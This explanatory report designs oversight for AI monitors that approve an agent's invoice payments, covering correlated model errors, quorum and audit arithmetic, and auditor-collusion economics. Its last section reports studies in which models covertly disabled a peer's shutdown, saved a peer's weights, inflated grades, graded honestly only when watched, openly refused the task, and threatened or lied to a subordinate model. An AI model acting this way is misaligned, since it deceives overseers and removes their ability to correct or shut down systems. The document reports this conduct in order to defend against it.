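Experiments are needed to determine whether language models from different developers fail on different inputs. The available measurements cover ordinary errors, such as wrong exam answers, and don't show whether two models would deliberately let the same bad payment through.

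*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models with the same architecture or developer agreed more often, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

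A model's product name is also a poor guide to the errors it will make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and a model from Writer, another developer, that have no publicly stated connection. They chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

The 60% figure can't be used directly as a correlation between monitors. An exam question has several wrong answers, but a monitor can get a false invoice wrong only by approving it. Two monitors that both err on the same false invoice therefore always agree, and the company needs to know how often both err.

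Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right. CAPA starts with the probability that the two models would choose the same answer, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracy that err independently:

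CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and, for simplicity, that each is certain of its answers. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that, by this measure, models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

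*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined errors in small models' rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of models, errors on the same question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between other models. Repeated answers from a single model varied independently around that model's typical error, so averaging many copies removes the variation but not the typical error.

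*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) revisited N-version programming with language models as the programmers. Mixing models helped far more than varying the prompt or the programming language. In groups of three programs, all 12 models gained more from being grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. Writing code differs from checking invoices, but the result is a reason to doubt that two copies of one monitor with different instructions can replace two different models.

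A test on a checking task found much less overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that Echo, a software security company, gave three leading models the same open-source code to audit in 2026. Of the 121 potential flaws, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Each model ran only once, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. Some of the flaws were probably false alarms too, since 13 of the 55 findings that Echo put through automated testing failed. Overlap would probably be greater in accounts payable, where every monitor must judge every invoice instead of choosing where to look.

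### Questions that every model gets wrong

The worst false invoices for the company are those that all of its monitors miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies the corresponding rate for question answering, the share β of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that always returns the answer of one of its models has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. A small example with four false invoices, A to D, shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β.

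| | First monitor misses | Second monitor misses | Third monitor misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A, B | A, C | A, D | A |
| Group 2 | A, B | A, C | B, C | None |

In both groups, each monitor misses half the false invoices and each pair of monitors has one miss in common, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the first group would let through a quarter of the false invoices, while the second would catch them all.

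The paper tested 67 models from 21 providers, and a later audit found that no problem in its set of 330 mathematics problems had defeated all 67. In June 2026 the paper had reported 17 such problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the models' pairwise correlations. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the project's web page, explained in September that 16 of the 17 were grading errors, such as reference answers that no response could match, and the other was an answer that had been cut off. The only shared failure left was one question out of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and raters judged that question ambiguous.

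An older result on the same test now calls for similar caution. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Some of those may have been real blind spots, but errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

The corrected figures are encouraging for large groups, but the invoice company has only two or three monitors, and a pair can share many mistakes that another model would catch. The audit also matters for the company's own tests, because if someone mislabels an honest invoice as false, every good monitor will approve it and the company will think it has found a blind spot.

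### Judges that prefer their own work

A monitor that reads the agent's explanation for a payment as well as the invoice is judging another model's writing. Early studies found that language models acting as judges rate their own output more favourably, a tendency called self-preference. Goel and colleagues later showed that judges also favour models similar to themselves. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (March 2026) still listed self-preference as a reason for caution when one AI model evaluates another.

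These results concern scores for answer quality and don't show that a judge would pass a payment it recognised as false. But a small bias could change the decision in a borderline case. With the earlier threshold of 0.4, a persuasive explanation that lowers an invoice's suspicion score from 0.42 to 0.38 would release the payment.

The company can test for this bias by giving a monitor the same false invoices in three forms: with the agent's explanation, with the same explanation reworded by an unrelated model, and with no explanation. Because all the invoices are false, a higher approval rate for the agent's own wording cannot be due to the agent being right more often. The simplest remedy is to hide the explanation until the monitor has recorded a verdict on the documents.

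### Testing candidates on the same invoices

A company that wants monitors with different weaknesses can look for them as follows:

1. Choose candidates from several developers, including some that are less accurate, and ask each supplier which base model its product uses.
2. Collect false invoices of every kind that matters, along with honest ones, and keep them away from whoever trains or instructs the monitors.
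3. Run every candidate on all of the invoices, several times, without showing it the other verdicts.
4. Check the label of any false invoice that every candidate approved.
5. For each pair, count the false invoices that both missed and calculate the correlation.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the two monitors' miss rates and m₁₂ the share of false invoices that both miss. The correlation is

ρ = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

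Suppose the company tests three candidates on 1,000 false invoices. Ash and Birch each miss 60, while Cedar misses 150.

| Pair | False invoices both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 40 | 0.65 |
| Ash and Cedar | 15 | 0.07 |
| Birch and Cedar | 18 | 0.11 |

Ash works best with Cedar, even though Cedar alone misses two and a half times as many false invoices as Birch does.

The correlation can be misleading if one candidate is much weaker than the other. Suppose a strong monitor misses 1% of false invoices and a weak one misses 20%, including all those the strong one misses. The weak monitor is useless as a backup, yet the correlation is only 0.2. The company should therefore also count how many of the false invoices missed by its best monitor each other candidate caught.

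Results also depend on the mix of test invoices. A set of easy cases can make two monitors look independent when both fail on the same rare type of forgery, so the company should report joint misses separately for each type. Running each candidate monitor only once also adds error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers to every question from each model and compares all 25 pairings of answers between two models. With the same method, the company could tell whether two monitors reliably miss an invoice together or did so once by chance.

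Small numbers of joint misses limit the precision of all these estimates. Fifteen joint misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.8% to 2.5%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft require. Invoices pose a milder version of this problem. If each monitor misses one false invoice in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one about once in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that, the company would need to test about three million false invoices without a joint miss.

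### How many monitors the company really has

A standard formula converts n correlated monitors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that each gives a suspicion score whose error has variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the n scores then has error variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With independent monitors, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

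n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 2 monitors | 3 monitors | 9 monitors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three monitors count as 1.5 independent monitors and nine count as 1.8, and the total will never be more than two however many the company buys. The formula is therefore useful for showing how little the company gains by adding more monitors of the same kind.

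The formula assumes that all the monitors are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the company averages their scores. It does not give the probability that all of them miss an invoice. If two monitors each miss 1% of false invoices and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.505% of false invoices. Treating them as 1.33 independent monitors would give 0.01 to the power 1.33, or about 0.2%, which is less than half the correct rate. The four-invoice example is more extreme, because both groups there have an effective number of exactly three. The company should use the formula to decide whether more monitors are worth testing, and use joint misses to choose between them.

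### The best monitor or a different one

A group of models does not always outperform its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often won the vote. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also concludes that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beats the best one unless the system has a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

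Monitors' verdicts on payments are easier to combine because the company doesn't have to know immediately which monitor is right. If any monitor objects, the company can hold the payment and ask the warehouse. Under this rule, adding a weak monitor to a strong one cannot let more false invoices through, as long as the strong monitor still reviews everything by the same standard. Adding weak monitors can let more through if the decision is made by majority vote. For example, if the best monitor misses 2% of false invoices and two weaker ones both miss the same 12%, the weaker two can outvote the best one, and at least 12% get paid.

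A weaker monitor usually raises more false alarms. Suppose the company receives 10,000 honest invoices a month and 20 false ones for $8,000 each. Birch flags 1% of the honest invoices and Cedar flags 5%. Ash flags few of the honest invoices that either of them flags.

| Monitors | False invoices paid per month | Expected loss | Extra honest invoices held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash alone | 1.2 | $9,600 | – |
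| Ash and Birch | 0.8 | $6,400 | About 100 |
| Ash and Cedar | 0.3 | $2,400 | About 500 |

Cedar saves $4,000 more than Birch but creates 400 more checks. Ignoring the difference in running costs, Cedar is the better partner only if a check costs less than $10.

However, greater diversity does not always make up for lower accuracy. By the earlier arithmetic, two monitors that each miss 1% of false invoices, with a correlation of 0.5, let fewer through than two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.1. So although more capable models make more similar mistakes, a pair of them can still catch more false invoices than a more varied pair of weak models.

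Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software justifies its wider drawbacks. Airbus used it in the A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements, though Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing did use different types of processor. A company with monitors from three developers has a similar burden, because it must maintain three sets of instructions and retest each monitor whenever its supplier changes the model. If no available model differs enough from the best one to justify this work, the company may gain more by giving a second monitor different evidence.

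## Checking against independent records and random audits

A monitor from another developer still has to judge the documents it receives, and it may approve a forged delivery note as readily as the first monitor did. An independent record of an action is evidence that the agent did not produce and cannot alter. At the invoice company, the best example is the goods receipt, which warehouse staff enter when they unload and count a delivery.

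Such a record can survive collusion because colluders can change only what they control. Suppose the agent and both monitors agree to pay $8,000 for goods that never came. They can approve the payment and write convincing reasons for it, but they cannot create a goods receipt. Anyone outside the group who compares payments with receipts will find one missing, without needing to know whether or how the three communicated. If the company compares them before it pays, the colluders cannot get the money out without the warehouse clerk's help.

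The comparison has to be outside the group's control, since a colluding monitor could falsely report a match. A short program can make the comparison. In Tirole's model, the supervisor's silence is valuable because nobody else has the proof, so an independent check also weakens the supervisor's bargaining position.

### The three-way match

Accountants call the standard version of this check a three-way match. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's *Three-way match* defines it as matching the supplier's invoice against the purchase order and shipping documents before posting the invoice. According to GEP, which sells purchasing software, one document is not enough because an order shows what the company meant to buy, a receipt shows what arrived, and an invoice shows only what the supplier claims.

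Suppose the company orders 200 pump filters, and some are missing from the delivery.

| | Purchase order | Goods receipt | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Purchasing officer | Warehouse clerk | Supplier |
| Quantity | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Price each | $40 | – | $42 |
| Total | $8,000 | – | $8,400 |

The matching program works as follows:

1. Find the purchase order and check that it names the same supplier.
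2. Compare the quantity on the invoice with the receipt. Twenty filters are missing.
3. Compare the price with the order. It is $2 too high.
4. Check whether the company has already paid for any of the 180 filters.
5. Compare the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier's file.
6. Hold the invoice, or pay 180 × $40 = $7,200 and query the remaining $1,200.

The fourth step stops a supplier from using one delivery to support two invoices with different numbers. GAO lists protection against duplicate payment among the essential controls. The fifth step is necessary because the three documents show how much the company owes, but not where to send the money. Before anyone changes the supplier's file, an employee should phone the supplier on a number already on file.

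GAO also accepts payment systems that use no invoices, provided the other controls work. The company could calculate the payment by multiplying the quantity received by the price on the order. That would remove the document an outside fraudster can most easily forge, but any error in the order or the receipt would then go straight into the payment.

Small differences are common, so companies usually allow a tolerance. If the program ignores differences of up to 2%, a supplier can add $160 to every $8,000 invoice. On 10,000 such invoices a month, this could cost the company up to $1.6 million a month. The program should therefore add up the differences for each supplier and stop when the total gets too large.

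The match's reliability also depends on who can write each record. An agent that can create purchase orders and edit goods receipts could supply all the evidence for its own payment. A clerk who sees the ordered quantity on the screen may copy it instead of counting the boxes, so the receipt only repeats the order. The company can prevent this by hiding the quantity until the clerk has entered a count.

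### Purchases without a goods receipt

Services are harder to match because no goods are delivered. GEP suggests using an approved timesheet or a confirmation of completion as the receipt. These records are useful only if someone other than the supplier and the agent can vouch for them.

| Purchase | Possible record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The company's own meter reading | Little, if the supplier cannot adjust the meter |
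| Hours of repair work | Timesheet and building-entry log | Whether the worker repaired anything |
| Advice or design | Confirmation from the manager who ordered it | Poor work that the manager wants to excuse |
| Deposit on a machine | None until delivery | A supplier that takes the money and disappears |

GAO's *Payment Processing*, a 2005 letter about electronic billing for transport services, calls for controls to ensure that the services were allowed and necessary, as well as performed. Necessity is especially difficult to check against a record. If a purchasing officer orders unneeded filters from a friend's company, the order, receipt and invoice can all match.

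For many tasks outside accounts payable, no independent record exists when the agent finishes. If an agent recommends a lawsuit settlement, a monitor can check the agent's quotations from the case file, but no database contains the right settlement amount. To check that kind of work, the company may have to pay someone to redo a sample of it.

### Counting sources instead of votes

When monitors read different records, the company needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Computer scientists faced a similar problem with data stored on several servers, some of which might return false copies. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) worked out when someone reading the data can still rely on the answer. A Byzantine fault is one in which a server may do anything, including return false data.

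The theory starts with a fail-prone system, which is a list of sets of servers. At least one of these sets must contain all the faulty servers. The simplest list contains every group of f servers. A more informative list groups servers that share a location, an administrator or the same hardware and software. The reader accepts an answer only if no single set contains all the servers that gave it, which guarantees that at least one of them is correct. If any f servers may fail, the reader needs f + 1 matching answers.

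Stored data add a complication, because a reader cannot tell a slow server from a dead one and so cannot wait for them all. Each read or write instead uses a quorum, a group of servers that overlaps with every other quorum. If f of the n servers may be faulty, the reader can count on replies from only n − f. Two groups of that size may share as few as n − 2f servers. Up to f of those may lie, and at least f + 1 must be correct, so

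n − 2f ≥ 2f + 1, or n > 4f.

A system therefore needs at least five servers to tolerate one faulty server. The invoice company can use fewer monitors because it is deciding on a single payment and can hold the money until every monitor has responded.

The rule for accepting an answer still matters. Suppose the company has five monitors. Three read the supplier's invoice, one reads the goods receipt and one reads the purchase order. A convincing forged invoice could fool all three invoice monitors, and a majority vote would then approve it. In the next table, each monitor also rejects 2% of honest invoices, independently of the others.

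| Rule for paying | Stops a forgery that fools only the three invoice readers? | Honest invoices held up, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | No | 1 |
| Four approvals | Yes | 38 |
| All five approvals | Yes | 961 |
| Approvals from two different sources | Yes | 4 |

The two-source rule gives less protection against a forged goods receipt. If the forgery fools the one monitor that reads the receipt, a mistaken approval from any monitor reading another source is enough to release the payment. Under the four-approval rule, three other monitors would have to be wrong. For large payments, the company should keep its rule that one refusal stops the payment. It should use the two-source rule where so many delays would be too expensive.

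*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, October 2026) reports that, at the same level of safety, a source-counting rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

Monitors that use different sources can still collude, so the company's list should also group monitors by the base model they come from. If all five come from one base model that may be misaligned, they form a single set, and by Malkhi and Reiter's test even five approvals are not enough. The matching program is not in that set, so the company can count its agreement separately.

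### The arithmetic of random audits

Where records are missing or too expensive to check every time, the company can investigate a random sample. Suppose it audits 5% of approved payments, and an audit detects 80% of the bad ones. One bad payment then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of detection. If the draws and the detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n bad payments is

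1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Bad payments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

The company has an even chance of catching at least one bad payment after about 17 of them. On average, the first one it catches is the 25th, and by then it has paid out $192,000 on the previous 24, at $8,000 each. It may recover some of that by reviewing the supplier's earlier invoices.

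Audits therefore deter repeated wrongs much better than a single irreversible one. An agent that makes one false payment of $2 million has a 96% chance of escaping detection. To deter a wrongdoer who cares only about money and keeps nothing if caught, a 4% risk of detection would have to carry a fine of more than 24 times the gain, and no such fine exists for an AI agent.

The company can improve its chance of catching fraud in large payments by auditing them all before it pays. Suppose it has 10,000 invoices a month, enough staff for 500 audits, and 100 invoices above $50,000. Auditing all 100 raises the chance of detecting a fraudulent one from 4% to 80%. The remaining 400 audits cover 4% of the smaller invoices, so a repeated small fraud now has an even chance of being caught after about 21 bad payments instead of 17. A GAO letter about the US housing department, *Validation After Payment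 on a Sampling Basis*, similarly endorses examining invoices in proportion to risk and sampling those under $2,500 that do not get a complete examination.

The formula also assumes that every bad payment is equally likely to be detected. If auditors miss 20% of them because they always overlook one kind of forgery, repetition will never expose that kind.

### A cheap auditor who may collude

An AI monitor can examine every invoice cheaply, while a person who visits the warehouse is expensive but harder for the agent to influence. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies a similar choice. In its model, shareholders employ a manager who knows more about the business than they do. They can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who is costly but never colludes. The paper shows that the best contract may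 include random external audits.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The internal auditor has proof that would cost the manager 100, so the manager would pay up to 100 to suppress it. If the bribe loses no value in the transfer, the shareholders have to offer the auditor a reward of 100 for an honest report, as in Tirole's model.

Now suppose an external auditor rechecks 20% of the cases in which the internal auditor reports finding nothing. The recheck always uncovers any hidden proof, and the internal auditor then loses 50. Silence is worth only 80 to the manager, who is still penalized one time in five. The internal auditor also expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 by keeping quiet, so a reward of 70 is now enough.

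If proof turns up a quarter of the time, the smaller reward saves 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 per period on average. The external auditor works in 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of periods, so the arrangement pays for itself if each external audit costs less than 50. (This treats the reward as a real cost that the shareholders cannot recover through a lower salary.)

Harsher punishment can make collusion harder to prevent. If the manager stands to lose 200 instead of 100, silence is worth 160, and the necessary reward rises from 70 to 150. Kofman and Lawarrée conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even when punishments have no upper limit.

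*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) describes shareholders who do not know whether their auditor is honest. A reward large enough to deter dishonest auditors also goes to honest ones, so tolerating some collusion may be cheaper. If one auditor in ten is dishonest and each hidden report costs 400, tolerance costs an average of 40 per report, which is less than paying every auditor a reward of 70. The invoice company should be wary of this reasoning, because if its monitors are copies of one model, it cannot expect the dishonest share to stay at one in ten.

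Random audits are hard to commit to because they are expensive and their randomness is hard to verify. Once the company believes that the threat of an audit has deterred fraud, checking an apparently honest payment seems a waste of money. In a model where the principal cannot commit to auditing, Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a principal has followed a random policy. The company could make its policy easier to check by selecting invoices with a fixed formula that uses a public lottery result drawn after the approvals. An assessor could then repeat the calculation and ask for the audit report on every selected invoice, whether the audits are voluntary or legally required.

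### The auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the best field evidence, a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

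The system's written rules were already strong. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

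The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, or back-checks, for a random 20% of readings. Half of these visits took place within about ten days of the audit.
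- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings lay just below it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at reformed plants than at other plants in the same period, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

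Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone would leave room for bribes, and if back-checks were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient because plants would choose whom to hire again. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately.

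An AI monitor may not respond to a bonus as an audit firm does, but the other changes are easy to adapt. The team that runs the agent should not choose the monitor or decide whether to renew its contract, and the company should judge the monitor by comparing its verdicts with rechecks. The false readings also suggest a test. If the company blocks invoices with suspicion scores above 0.4, an assessor can check whether unusually many invoices score just below 0.4. Such a cluster would not prove collusion, but those invoices would be a good place to start auditing.

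### Planting false invoices

Random audits reveal little about a monitor when bad payments are rare. Suppose 20 false invoices arrive each month. Even if the monitors approved all 20, an audit of 5% of approved invoices would include only one of them on average. The company could instead plant false invoices of its own and count how many the monitors catch.

Airport security services similarly test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal randomly changes something and checks whether the person on watch reports it. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution there already varied on its own.

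If a monitor catches all of 100 planted invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 3% of invoices like them. The planted invoices should resemble real ones in supplier, amount and layout, since a monitor might check an obvious test more carefully. Someone outside the accounts team should keep the list of planted invoices, and the payment program should cancel any approved ones before money leaves the bank.

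Where the company inserts a case determines what it learns. An invoice that arrives by the usual route tests the agent and the monitors together. One inserted as though the agent had proposed it tests only the monitors, and can also expose a monitor that knowingly passes false invoices. If there were 80 planted cases and 20 real ones, such a monitor would have an 80% chance of being caught each time it picked one at random to pass, compared with 4% under the random audits. But if the monitor has some way to recognise the agent's invoices, it can catch every planted case and still pass the agent's false ones.

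### Rewards for reporting

The company can also encourage the agent and monitors to report each other. Idowu and colleagues propose giving the largest reward to the first party to disclose, and smaller rewards for later or partial disclosures. They cite US experience suggesting that informers provide substantially more high-quality tips when they receive a share of the fines. Asking the agent and monitors directly also takes little effort, and some AI agents have admitted breaches when asked.

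Rewards can encourage threats as well as invented reports. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) show that payments meant to stop supervisors from taking bribes can encourage extortion, in which a supervisor threatens to report an honest agent who doesn't pay. In their model, the best design may allow some bribery but never extortion, because extortion punishes good behaviour and so weakens the reason to behave well, whereas a bribe at least costs the wrongdoer money.

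Honest mistakes can produce many false reports too. Suppose a monitor reports 18 of the month's 20 false invoices and 1% of the 10,000 honest ones. Of its 118 reports, 100 are wrong. If a check costs $10, checking every report costs $1,180 and saves $144,000, so the company can tolerate the errors. But if it paid for every report without checking, most of the money would go to mistaken reports.

It could instead pay a reward R for a report that proves correct and impose a penalty F for one that proves wrong. A monitor that responds to these incentives and thinks an invoice is false with probability p gains by reporting when pR > (1 − p)F, that is, when

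p > F / (R + F).

With R = 70 and F = 30, it should report anything it considers more than 30% likely to be false. Lowering the penalty would bring in more reports on doubtful invoices.

Rewards and penalties based on a monitor's reports work only if the company can find out which reports are correct. Khalil and colleagues recommend making information "hard", meaning that others can verify it. When the work being monitored is a consultant's advice, the company may have only the monitor's word against the agent's, and it should not give rewards or penalties on that basis.

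## Collusion without communication

Suppose the invoice company blocks every message between its agent and its monitors and gives them no common memory. A monitor could still collude with the agent by approving a false invoice. It might act to protect the agent, share the agent's dispositions because both descend from one base model, or predict what the agent will do and adjust its own actions to match. An auditor who searched for messages between them would find none.

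### A monitor that protects the agent

If the company retires any agent that submits too many false invoices, each rejection by the monitor brings the agent closer to shutdown. A monitor inclined to protect the agent may then approve a false invoice to keep the agent running, even without a request or an offer of anything in return.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu et al., 2026) tested whether language models protect each other in this way. The first results, reported in spring 2026, covered seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning added Claude Opus 4.5.

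In each scenario, a model works for a fictional company and receives an ordinary office task that concerns a second AI agent, its "peer". The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, sets out all six:

- In two scenarios, the model grades the peer's finances or its answers, and a company document states that a low grade means shutdown.
- One adds access to the setting that controls the shutdown.
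- Another compares runs in which the model believes that people are watching with runs in which it believes they are not.
- In the last two, the model tidies up a server that holds the peer's weights.

Doing the task properly always leads to the peer's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asks the model to prevent this.

The model learns about the peer from a note in its memory. The note describes 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other, and gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All three versions describe past contact, so comparing them shows the effect of good relations rather than of contact itself.

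For the grading tasks, the researchers subtracted a baseline. If a model inflated 30% of grades when a low grade meant shutdown and 10% when the documents didn't mention shutdown, its score would be 20 points. For changed settings and rescued files, they counted the share of runs in which each occurred, which could include some cases of carelessness.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all seven models protected a peer in some way. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97%. All seven also protected peers with a bad record to some degree, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when a peer was present and 1% of the time when it was alone.

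The models differed in how openly they did this. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The others mostly acted covertly, and some graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. At the invoice company, a monitor's open refusal to judge an invoice stops the payment and is logged, whereas a quietly inflated verdict releases the money. Open refusal causes trouble only where inaction favours the agent, such as when the company asks a monitor whether to suspend it. If the monitor declines to answer, the agent should be suspended until a person decides.

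### Loyalty, role-play or something else

A language model that reads about a trusted partner, and then about someone's plan to delete that partner, may continue a familiar plot. The researchers list this kind of role-play as one possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team does not know which explanation is right.

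Google DeepMind gave a reason for suspicion in March 2026, when it found that earlier experiments on self-preservation had depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, sabotage dropped to almost nothing. Song replied that her prompts contained none. However, they did tell the model to plan carefully, keep working and not wait for permission, which might encourage it to take initiative.

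The follow-up study moved two of the scenarios into ordinary commercial software for running agents, and models still protected their peers. In 16 instances an agent discovered that the peer's weights file was a dummy full of zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This evidence is ambiguous. The behaviour evidently doesn't depend on believing the file is real, but a model that was only playing a role could also carry on after noticing the file was fake.

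An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and when the original researchers reran that model with their set-up unchanged, their results also differed from their first ones. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model, which is another reason for the invoice company to retest its monitors after every update.

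The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low grade. Across four models, protection of the human and of the AI peer did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it also means that a company's monitor might cover for human employees as readily as for AI agents.

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models show a general solidarity with each other. It put models in charge of a subordinate model that refused a task. Every model tested from developers other than Anthropic threatened the subordinate, while Anthropic's did not. Gemini was among the models that also lied about the result, so a model family that protects a peer in one setting may threaten a subordinate in another.

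The supplement to the follow-up paper describes comparisons that can distinguish between some of these explanations. The company could adapt these comparisons to test its own monitors.

| Possible explanation | Comparison in the follow-up study | Version for an invoice monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The trust games suggest a story about loyalty | Replace them with chat about weather and travel | Replace praise for the agent with a plain record of past invoices |
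| A fictional company signals a test | Use the name of the model's real developer | Use the company's real suppliers and layouts |
| The model favours its own family | Give the peer a name from another family | Attribute the same invoice to another developer's agent |
| The prompt encourages initiative | Remove that part of the prompt | Ask only for a verdict on the documents |
| The model saves anything that looks valuable | Put a customer database in the peer's place | Threaten an old spreadsheet template instead of the agent |

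The most useful test for the company needs only two versions, one in which a rejection has no consequence for the agent and one in which one more rejection would retire it. Suppose the monitor misses 50 of 500 false invoices in the first version and 80 of a similar 500 in the second. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 16%, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. The company would know that it must keep the consequences for the agent out of the monitor's instructions, whatever the monitor's motive.

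### The Stuttgart and Oxford experiments

In autumn 2026, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford reported similar behaviour without an office task. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) attributes the study to the team of Stuttgart scientist Thilo Hagendorff. The agents' only task was to examine their surroundings, where they could discover that another agent was due to be shut down. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents from 17 models sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

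Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. The result for strangers is better evidence about the effect of past contact than the three trust scores are. A direct ban reduced sabotage but did not end it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.

Having an unrelated task to do almost completely stopped sabotage. This is encouraging for the invoice company, because its monitors always have invoices to check. But sabotage rose again when the task triggered the shutdown, and a monitor faces much the same situation when its rejections can get the agent retired.

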